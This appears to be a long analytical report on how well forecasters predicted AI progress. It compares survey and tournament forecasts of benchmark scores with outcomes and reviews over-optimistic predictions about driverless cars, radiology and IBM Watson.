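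This result depends on the date. Levermore published his analysis on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and he thought afterwards that GPT-4 probably met the standard for essays. He wrote the analysis quickly, as a blog post, and warned that his judgments were partly subjective and that laboratories might have done more in private than they disclosed. He also used only the forecasts of people who gave years, which were often earlier than those of people who gave probabilities. In a sample of ten tasks, he found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. Scoring the probabilities in 2023 was impractical because the shortest period the survey asked about was ten years.

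### The same forecasts after ten years

Those ten years ended in mid-2026. The table compares the forecasts from AI Impacts with what happened on five well-known tasks and the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The verdicts are approximate, because in most cases nobody ran a test that matches the survey's wording.

| Task, in the survey's terms | Year given for an even chance | Chance given by 2026 | Record to 2026 |
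|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2023 | 25% | Probably feasible in 2023 |
| Translate most kinds of text, in most popular languages, like a fluent speaker with no training in translation | 2023 | 50% | Probably feasible by 2024 |
| Write short, readable Python code for simple algorithms, from a specification and examples | 2026 | 50% | Feasible by February 2023 at the latest |
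| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2026 | 50% | Not yet |
| Write fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 2046 | 1% | No known case |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 5% | Reported in 2025 |

The essay forecast depended heavily on the form of the question. Researchers who were asked for a year chose 2023, while those who were asked for probabilities thought an even chance was 20 years away. The averaged forecast that Grace and colleagues published was 2026. According to OpenAI's results from March 2023, GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, an American test for able high-school students that includes essays. The first group was therefore about right, and the second was far too cautious.

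Machine translation improved roughly as the researchers expected. The survey's standard was a person who speaks both languages but has no skill at translating, a lower standard than many summaries of the survey suggest. The best language models of 2024 could probably match such a person on most texts in widely spoken languages, though someone who takes "most types of text" to include poetry and legal documents might disagree.

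The researchers' forecast for coding was clearly too late. They gave machines an even chance of writing something like a sorting program by 2026, but Levermore had already counted this as done more than three years before that date. By the end of 2025, the best system was scoring 81 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a much harder test. The forecast for truck driving was too early, since driverless trucks had begun carrying freight on a few American routes but could not do a truck driver's whole job.

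It is too early to judge the forecast about fiction, but researchers have become much more optimistic. In 2016, the averaged date for a machine writing bestselling fiction was 2049. In 2023, respondents thought it more likely than not within ten years, according to *Katja Grace*, TIME's profile of the head of AI Impacts.

On average, forecasters gave the five well-known tasks a 35 per cent chance of being achieved by 2026. Machines could do three of the five, or 60 per cent, so the forecasts appear to have been 25 points too low. The gap shrinks to 5 points if translation is judged not to count, since the share achieved is then 40 per cent. Five tasks are too few to support a general conclusion, particularly since language models account for all three successes.

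The Putnam forecast was much further off than any of these. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model's training data might have helped it. Even so, a gold-medal performance at the school Olympiad that summer had already shown that machines were close to the standard. The researchers had expected this to take about 25 years longer. In 2023 Levermore recorded that machines had not reached the standard, which counted in the researchers' favour. His balanced result fairly described the first six and a half years, but it came too early to include reasoning models' results in mathematics.

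## Forecasting tournaments on AI test scores

Unlike the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys, entrants in a forecasting tournament usually gain by being right, because the organisers pay prizes for accuracy and settle each question with a published figure on a fixed date. Most tournaments collect a range as well as a best guess from each entrant, so a critic can tell a small error from a result that the forecaster considered very unlikely. Several tournaments since 2021 have included AI test scores. These provide the best evidence that forecasters expected too little progress, although they repeatedly use the same few tests.

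### Four benchmarks in 2021

Steinhardt held his contest on Hypermind, a website whose forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. In August 2021 they predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. MATH is a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth benchmark measured robustness, meaning how often a system still labels a small photograph correctly after someone has altered it to cause a mistake.

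| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent confidence ranges. The shortfall on robustness worried Steinhardt because it suggested that AI systems were gaining capability faster than safety. Three of the four results exceeded the forecasts, but an unbiased group would underestimate at least three out of four about 31 per cent of the time. The evidence of underestimation is therefore the size of the two largest errors.

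The forecasters seriously underestimated progress on MATH, but they were far from predicting no change. They expected the best score, then 6.9 per cent, to nearly double within a year and to keep rising in ever larger steps, to 21 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2024 and 52 per cent in 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was wild. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) gives the best score by 1 January 2025 as 94.8 per cent.

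Timing also made the first year's error look larger. Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on the day the 2022 forecasts came due, and it raised the MATH record from about 7 per cent to 50. If Google had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high, though the forecast for 2023 would still have failed. When a record rises in jumps, whether a forecast is too low or too high can depend on the day it is checked.

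The forecasters may not have tried very hard. The prize for each benchmark was $5,000, shared among 60 to 70 people over four years, so the average entrant could expect about $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter, and some results may have fallen outside their ranges because of that limit. To check these explanations, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH record in 2026, with no limit on the range. The group put the chance of a score above 50 per cent at about one in four, and the record passed that mark four years early.

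### What the forecasters learned from it

After the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts. Two that he published in July 2022, for the MATH and MMLU records of June 2023, were well calibrated. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports outcomes of 69.6 per cent on MATH, slightly below his median forecast, and 86.4 per cent on MMLU, somewhat above his median for that test. Metaculus users had made much the same forecasts on the same day, and he thought theirs were a little better.

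He listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and guessed how many points each might add: more mathematical training data, better prompts, a larger model, and a better way of choosing among several answers. Most of these improvements were made. He had forgotten that a larger model would probably also learn from more text, and that the next record-holder might have less specialised training than Minerva. The first oversight tended to make his forecast too low and the second too high, so they may have partly cancelled out.

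The Hypermind forecasters did worse, even though they had an extra month and could read what Steinhardt had written. Their 2023 range for MATH included the actual result, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 per cent when Steinhardt published his own. He had pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74 per cent, so their forecast for the next year was lower than what developers could nearly have achieved at the time.

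An entrant in the contest suggested as one reason that people who knew little about AI may have stayed close to the current score, which Hypermind plotted beside the question. The same entrant had declined to forecast MMLU at all after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did. So some of what looks like poor judgment in these contests was a lack of access, since outsiders in August 2022 could not have known what OpenAI already had.

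*The AI Risk Spectrum* says that forecasters "again underestimated progress" in the 2023 round. That is fair to the Hypermind group on MMLU but not to Steinhardt or Metaculus. Metaculus users overestimated progress on MATH. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median of 76.3 per cent for June 2023, with the middle half of the forecast between 70.7 and 79.5, and the actual score was 69.6 per cent. They underestimated progress on MMLU, with a median of 83 per cent according to a reader's comment under *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, so they made one error in each direction, which is about what an unbiased crowd would produce.

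When Steinhardt judged the first results in July 2022, he thought that AI experts had been even further off than the paid forecasters. A year later he thought the experts had been more accurate. He suspected that effort explained part of the change. He had based his first judgment of the experts on hallway conversations, but in the second year they wrote down numbers and could win a little money. If he is right, an official who informally consults a few prominent researchers will get a worse forecast than those researchers could give.

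### AI and climate technology in one tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can show whether forecasters underrate technology in general, because its questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half specialists in the subjects covered. They worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive written arguments as well as for accuracy. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

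Four of the 38 questions concerned AI benchmarks or the Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
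| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better in every row, but there may not have been many of them. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar counts only five to nine AI specialists on the tournament's questions about general AI. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, replacing a couple of them could have changed the right-hand column substantially.

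The superforecasters started even lower. In the first stage, at about the time that Minerva scored 50 per cent on MATH, they were 95 per cent sure that the 2024 record would not exceed 55 per cent. Steinhardt notes that the specialists may have done better simply because they had heard of Minerva. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, and someone in the tournament cited Steinhardt's first contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the group's final forecasts were still too low.

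Hadshar's summary of the teams' written arguments suggests why. Those who expected slow progress pointed out that past forecasts of advanced AI, including Kurzweil's, had often been wrong. They thought that training data might run out, or that making models larger might stop helping. When a teammate brought up the impressive progress of the last few years, one reply was that this gave too much weight to the recent past and too little to the longer view. Some of the forecasters accused of clinging to the recent past were therefore deliberately discounting it, as defenders of caution recommend, and this misled them on these four questions.

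Participants expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. The specialists also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure and sixty times the true one. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists were more optimistic about their own field than the superforecasters were, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. This optimism is a simpler explanation for the AI specialists' better forecasts than superior insight, though four or six questions are too few to settle it.

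The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that always forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. On the AI questions, a no-change forecast would have done badly because every score rose. An assessor who had learned from the whole tournament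 to expect less change would therefore have forecast most subjects better but AI even worse.

The tournament's longer-range questions are still open. The superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists, and the AI specialists gave 9 per cent. The superforecasters' median date for an "advanced AI" was 2060, and the specialists' was 2046. To qualify, a single system would have to pass a two-hour conversation test against a determined questioner, answer expert questions, solve job-interview programming problems and learn the computer game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

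The institute found hardly any correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the benchmark results don't show whom to trust on these dates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had a financial reason to argue well.

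Some of the long-range forecasts were also inconsistent, even among people who were careful about test scores two years ahead. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, but only a 3 per cent chance that it would do so before 2100. The specialists from all fields gave 16 per cent and 10 per cent. The probability for 2100 can't be lower, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100.

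### Test scores and everything around them

The Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed had a different mix of questions. Besides benchmark scores, computing power and numbers of research papers, they covered economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. The questions ran from six months to more than six years ahead, and *2020 forecasting in review* gives the rewards as $50,000.

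Prieto found that forecasts were too low for benchmarks, too high for computing power and papers, and slightly too high for the economic measures, though this last error was small enough to be chance. The difference between benchmarks and the rest was much less likely to be chance. When forecasters expected too much, they were often badly wrong, with the true value falling in the lowest tenth of their range more often than between that tenth and the middle. The same crowd that underestimated benchmark results had also made definite predictions of rapid change that failed.

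Prieto considered but distrusted the interpretation that AI improved quickly on tests while money, attention and equipment lagged behind, partly because most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it. Forecasts of technology companies' market value in 2021 or 2022 can't show how investors would behave once language models were widely known.

The crowd's forecasts were also not very accurate. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely earns zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved questions about quantities, and about three forecasts in ten scored below zero. So much inaccuracy makes a moderate bias hard to detect. Two other sets of questions gave no clearer evidence of bias. An analysis from July 2021 covered 64 resolved AI questions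 on Metaculus and found weak, inconclusive signs that users expected faster progress than occurred. A smaller tournament in 2019 and 2020, whose entrants included AI safety specialists, showed no bias in the 34 questions that had resolved.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) raises a different doubt about the tournament, which is that nobody had tied some of its questions to a particular decision. The first questions included how many papers on language processing would appear between 2021 and 2030, and what share of the American economy software and information services would make up at the end of 2030. A government that learned in 2021 that the number of papers would grow more slowly than expected would have had little reason to act. Overestimates on questions like these can offset underestimates of test scores in a statistical table, but the underestimates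 are still just as serious.

### Forecasts made since 2024

The institute found a more troubling error in biology. Around the beginning of 2025, it asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when an AI system would match a team of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. The median answer in each group was 2030 or later. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 that April, and it appeared to match such a team when the institute and the test's developers compared them.

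When a forecast proves wrong by five years or more within a few months, misjudging the speed of progress can hardly explain the error. The specialists must largely have misjudged what AI systems could do at the time, as readers of old papers about BERT did in Bowman's examples. They knew virology, but few had reason to test the newest language models regularly. Up-to-date test results would probably have helped them more than better forecasting technique. The superforecasters had less excuse, since finding out the current state of things is a large part of forecasting.

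By 2026 superforecasters no longer always gave the latest dates. In February 2026 the institute published the fifth round of its survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. In one question, respondents predicted when AI systems would beat the standard superforecasters set in 2024 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting skill. The median superforecaster chose 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. This fits the idea that people who understand a task well can tell when a machine is catching up with them.

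Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters expected an early win for AI because of how the benchmark works. People set the standard once, in 2024, while new AI systems attempt it every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. Many of the questions are also about weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to numbers gives machines an advantage. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in machines not replacing them, but the objection is sound. It also means that if an AI system meets the standard before 2028, critics could treat the experts' forecast of 2030 as an underestimate of AI when the experts had only overrated the benchmark.

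A much older Metaculus question, on when "weakly general AI" will arrive, provides evidence against a lasting bias. It requires a single system to do well in a conversation test and a school mathematics exam, resolve ambiguous pronouns, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* with limited practice. Hadshar notes that the median forecast in October 2022 was 2028. After GPT-4 came out the following spring, the median moved earlier, to about 2026. In Metaculus's July 2026 list of questions, it was back at August 2028.

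Anyone who took the 2026 date seriously after GPT-4 was probably too hopeful. If forecasters had kept underestimating AI, they would have had to move the date earlier repeatedly, but it hardly moved in nearly four years. Part of the drift toward later dates is automatic, because each month that passes without the event rules out an early date. The definition may also be pushing the date later, since no laboratory has much commercial reason to train its best language model on a computer game from 1984. A system could be far more useful than the question's writers imagined and still not meet the definition.

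By contrast, the median forecast on Metaculus's harder question, about the first general AI system, moved from 2040 in October 2022 to October 2032 in July 2026. The gap between the two questions' median dates shrank from twelve years to about four. Users seem to have become less impressed by the easier milestone and much less convinced that the harder one is far behind it. A critic could find evidence for either view on Metaculus by choosing which question to quote.

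### How many separate surprises there were

Together, these results provide less evidence than they appear to, because they share questions. Steinhardt's contest, his own forecasts, the persuasion tournament and Metaculus all covered MATH and MMLU. When several groups get the same questions wrong, we learn something about forecasters, but we don't get several separate tests of whether AI usually beats expectations.

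The strength of the evidence for bias in the persuasion tournament depends heavily on whether its four AI results were independent. If a group is unbiased, the chance it gave to a result at least as good as the real one should average about 50 per cent over many questions. The superforecasters averaged 9.7 per cent on the four AI questions, and the specialists averaged 24.6 per cent. If the results were independent and each group is treated as a single forecaster, an unbiased forecaster would average 9.7 per cent or less about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6 per cent or less about once in 25. If the four questions were in effect one question, those chances would rise to about one in ten and one in four.

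The truth is between these extremes, and probably nearer the second. Only a few advances produced the records. DeepMind's Chinchilla set the 2022 record on MMLU, and Minerva set that year's record on MATH. GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MMLU, and OpenAI researchers trained it further to set that year's record on MATH. Reasoning models then scored about 95 per cent on MATH and won the Olympiad gold. These four surprises were all language models, and each built on the ones before. Even if they had been independent, four errors would all fall in the same direction by chance one time in eight, if nobody had said beforehand which direction to expect.

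Chance is a poor explanation for the size of the errors, however, because the forecasters gave narrow ranges and some results fell far outside them. Part of the problem was overconfidence, which needs a different correction from continuity bias. People quote the median, but here the upper end of the range mattered more. A forecaster who had kept the same median for MATH in 2022 but given a serious chance to a score of 50 per cent would still have been too low, but a reader planning for the next year would have known to prepare for a much better system.

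*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of the accuracy of researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Steinhardt's improvement in a single year suggests that such practice can help. More rounds would distinguish lasting bias from a few bad years, provided that the organisers also included questions on robotics, scientific work, reliability and resistance to deliberate attack. Forecasters' results on another twenty questions about language-model exams would mostly depend on a single guess about how capable the next model would be.

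## Predictions that ran too fast: self-driving cars, radiology and IBM Watson

In August 2016 Ford announced that a driverless car without a steering wheel would be carrying its customers in 2021. That November Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, saying neural networks would soon read scans better than doctors. Meanwhile, IBM was selling hospitals software that gave advice on treating cancer. It was based on Watson, the computer that had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011. Defenders of cautious forecasts often cite these three cases, which involve driving and hospital work, areas the forecasting tournaments hardly covered.

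### The dates that carmakers and ministers gave

In a press release reproduced in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), Ford promised that a "high-volume" self-driving vehicle for ride-hailing services would be available in 2021. The vehicle would be level 4, meaning it would drive itself in certain conditions without a person ready to take over. Ford planned to have about 30 test cars on the road by the end of 2016, which it said would be the largest test fleet of any carmaker. BMW and Volvo were also planning driverless cars by 2021, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*.

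General Motors (GM) gave an even earlier date, telling investors in November 2017 to expect a "commercial launch at scale" in big cities in 2019, with no backup driver in the car, according to the Associated Press. The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* quotes GM's president, Dan Ammann, as saying the company would be ready by then "if we continue on our current rate of change". He was extrapolating from GM's recent progress, even for the most complex streets.

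In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla did not make the drive in 2017. It opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to watch the car.

The British government said in its November 2017 budget that it wanted fully self-driving cars, without a human operator, on British roads by 2021. This was an aim and not quite a forecast, but ministers presumably thought the date was possible. They may have taken it from the industry, since Ford, BMW and Volvo had all named the same year. Parliament did not pass the main law on driverless cars until May 2024. In 2026 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, still described its London service as a plan.

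Ford gave up on driverless cars in October 2022, when it closed Argo AI, the Pittsburgh company that it owned jointly with Volkswagen and that had been developing the cars. Ford took a charge of $2.7 billion. According to the Associated Press' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*, Ford's technology chief, Doug Field, thought that driverless cars still needed a breakthrough and that wide deployment would need further advances after that. The laser and radar sensors, for example, cost too much to put in large numbers of cars. Jim Farley, the chief executive, called profitable driverless cars at scale "a long way off" (Fortune, 2022).

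GM's driverless unit, Cruise, missed the 2019 date, but by 2022 it was carrying passengers in San Francisco without drivers, and GM expected it to earn $1 billion in revenue in 2025. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Its engineers had programmed it to pull over after a collision, which is usually the safe thing to do. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 GM left the robotaxi business. KQED reports that GM blamed the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. GM turned instead to driver assistance for private cars (GM, 2024).

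Waymo's growth shows that the carmakers' idea was achievable but took longer than they predicted. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's cars gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, when it operated in 15 markets. Sacra, an investor-research site, puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in November 2026. If that counts as high volume, Waymo reached it about five years after the date Ford gave for its own cars.

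Farley's 2022 forecast therefore looks too cautious about scale, although he may still be right about profit. Sacra estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026, when Waymo (2026) announced that it had raised $16 billion.

Waymo has set ambitious dates too. Waymo (2025) wrote in December that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It had more than tripled its annual rides that year, so the goal must have looked modest. In November 2026 it still reported only more than half a million rides a week. About 357,000 of those were in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the state's weekly figure for September was only 8 per cent above April's. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles in the state that summer without a rider.

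### Why the last part of reliability takes so long

It is much easier to build a car that drives well for an hour than one that drives a hundred million miles without killing anyone. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove they had met that standard.

In 2013 road crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Suppose that a driverless fleet has the same death rate, F per mile. The chance that it covers n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. A clean record is good evidence that the fleet is safer than this only if the chance of such a record would otherwise have been small, and statisticians usually set the limit at 5 per cent. Solving for n gives:

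n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

The fault-free distance needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the failure rate, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. To show that a fault now occurs less than once in a million miles, engineers need about three million miles without it. For a fault that occurs once in a hundred million miles, they need about three hundred million. Each tenfold improvement in reliability therefore takes ten times as much driving to confirm.

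Proving that the cars are better than people by a modest margin takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing the difference with 95 per cent confidence. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters little here, because a fleet with this death rate would be involved in about a hundred deaths over that distance. The estimate of 275 million miles does not use a bell curve.

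From 2009 to 2015 Google's cars, which later became Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, less than half a per cent of the 275 million needed to demonstrate safety. It was therefore foreseeable that road driving was unlikely to provide that proof by 2021. But companies did not wait for it. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 with far fewer than 275 million miles, so the difficulty of proving safety does not fully explain the delay.

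Rare situations also made the cars take longer to build than expected. Engineers fix the common failures first. The remaining failures are rarer, so the cars have to drive further to encounter each one, and fixing one can cause another. JASON listed roadworks among the difficulties in 2017, and they were still causing problems nine years later.

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing. It suspended them in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. After making corrections, it brought the trips back gradually from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get round police cars that were deliberately holding up traffic.

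California's vehicle regulator called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Nobody was hurt in either incident. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* also mentions problems off the freeways, including investigations into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses and a car that drove through an active crime scene.

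Part of the reliability that carmakers expected from software still comes from people. Remote staff help Waymo's cars in many awkward situations. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops where staff helped in California from July to September 2026, or about one every 200 miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" rather than autonomous, because so many people work behind the scenes.

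Waymo's safety record is nevertheless strong. The company says that in 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. It estimates that it avoided 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185, or 68 per 100 million miles, compared with about 380 for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's national figure is only 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The two human rates count somewhat different things, but much of the gap arises because Waymo compares its cars with people driving on city streets, where crashes are far more frequent than on freeways.

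City driving is the right comparison for a city taxi, but the result may not apply elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so miles driven two years ago may be weak evidence about today's cars. There is even less evidence on deaths. The 270 million miles would almost satisfy Kalra and Paddock's test if nobody had died, but in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Waymo did not cause that crash, but a comparison that counts deaths regardless of fault has to include it.

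### Hinton's advice about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The five years ended in 2021 and the ten years in November 2026, and hospitals still wanted more radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists that year, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the country had 29 per cent fewer radiologists than it needed, and expected the shortfall to reach 39 per cent by 2029.

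By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 900 AI tools for radiology, about three quarters of all the AI medical devices on its list. Most do one thing, such as flagging a possible stroke on a brain scan, so a hospital would need many of them to cover everything a radiologist might notice. The advisers who expected in 2016 that each job would need its own AI system were wrong about language but are still right about most of radiology.

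Hinton was closer to the truth about capability. A Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which software first estimated the risk and a single radiologist read the low-risk images. Screening with the software found more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, although a radiologist still looked at every image. The final results, published in January 2026, showed no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings.

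Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers followed radiologists at three hospitals and found that reading images took up about 36 per cent of the radiologists' time. Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan to order, perform procedures such as biopsies, talk to patients and teach. If software did half of the reading, it would free about 18 per cent of a radiologist's time, and growth in the number of scans could soon fill that time.

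In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may well have meant only that, but his advice to stop training radiologists would make sense only if reading images were nearly all they did. Hinton is also one of the researchers who now think they expected too little of AI in general, so the same person can make both kinds of error.

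### Watson in the cancer clinic

IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told colleagues in October 2013 that she hoped Watson would bring in $10 billion a year within ten years. That month the MD Anderson Cancer Center, a University of Texas hospital in Houston, announced that it was using Watson in a project to help doctors treat leukaemia. The system would suggest treatments based on a patient's records and the medical literature.

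In November 2016, the university's auditors reported that MD Anderson had spent $62 million on the project and that doctors were not using the system to treat patients. Nobody had adapted the system to work with the hospital's new electronic records.

The auditors examined how the hospital had awarded and paid for its contracts, and they wrote that they were offering no opinion on Watson's scientific basis or abilities. The audit is therefore weak evidence about the technology, though critics often cite it as proof that Watson did not work. It is good evidence that the project failed.

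There is better evidence about Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, the product suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding for a man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. The hospital said the case was part of its testing and did not involve a real patient. According to the documents, the developers had trained the product on a small number of invented cases, and its advice reflected the preferences of a few specialists.

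Other results were more favourable. Doctors at a hospital in Bangalore compared Watson's recommendations with those of their own specialist panel in 638 breast cancer cases, and the two agreed in 93 per cent. This is reassuring about safety, but a hospital gains little by paying for advice its doctors already give. To show that Watson improved treatment, IBM would have needed evidence that patients did better when doctors used it.

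In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health data and imaging products to the investment firm Francisco Partners. IBM had recognised a use for AI several years before it had a suitable method. Doctors can now ask large language models the kind of questions Watson was meant to answer, but these models owe little to Watson.

### Who made these errors, and about what

The table sorts the main predictions and adds one from the 2016 AI Impacts survey for comparison.

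| Prediction | Kind of forecaster | Object | Late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: a high-volume driverless vehicle in 2021 | Seller | Deployment | Late for the industry, never for Ford |
| GM, 2017: driverless service at scale in 2019 | Seller | Deployment | Late for the industry, never for GM |
| Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Seller | Deployment | Late, still far short |
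| Rometty, 2013: Watson earning $10 billion a year within ten years | Seller | Deployment | Never |
| British government, 2017: driverless cars by 2021 | Official body | Deployment | Late |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists within five or ten years | Prominent individual | Capability | Late, partly met |
| Hinton, 2016: no need to train more radiologists | Prominent individual | Deployment | Wrong so far |
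| AI Impacts respondents, 2016: an even chance of a machine truck driver by 2026 | Surveyed median | Capability | Late |

Half of these predictions came from people with something to sell. Ford, for example, announced its 2021 date together with plans to double its Silicon Valley workforce. Such errors are weak evidence about the judgment of government panels or surveyed researchers.

The researchers made a much smaller mistake than the companies. They gave machines an even chance of driving trucks, which earns a Brier penalty of 0.25, while a forecaster who had been 90 per cent sure would have received 0.81. The mistakes of official bodies are harder to excuse. The British government and the Stanford panel, which thought in 2016 that autonomous transport would soon be commonplace, were not selling self-driving cars, but they may have relied too much on people who were.

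Most of the errors concerned deployment, although with cars it is hard to separate deployment from capability. A prototype that drives well for a hundred miles has a real capability, but its owner cannot remove the driver until the car is reliable over millions of miles. In 2017, GM treated fast progress on the prototype as a measure of progress towards that reliable car.

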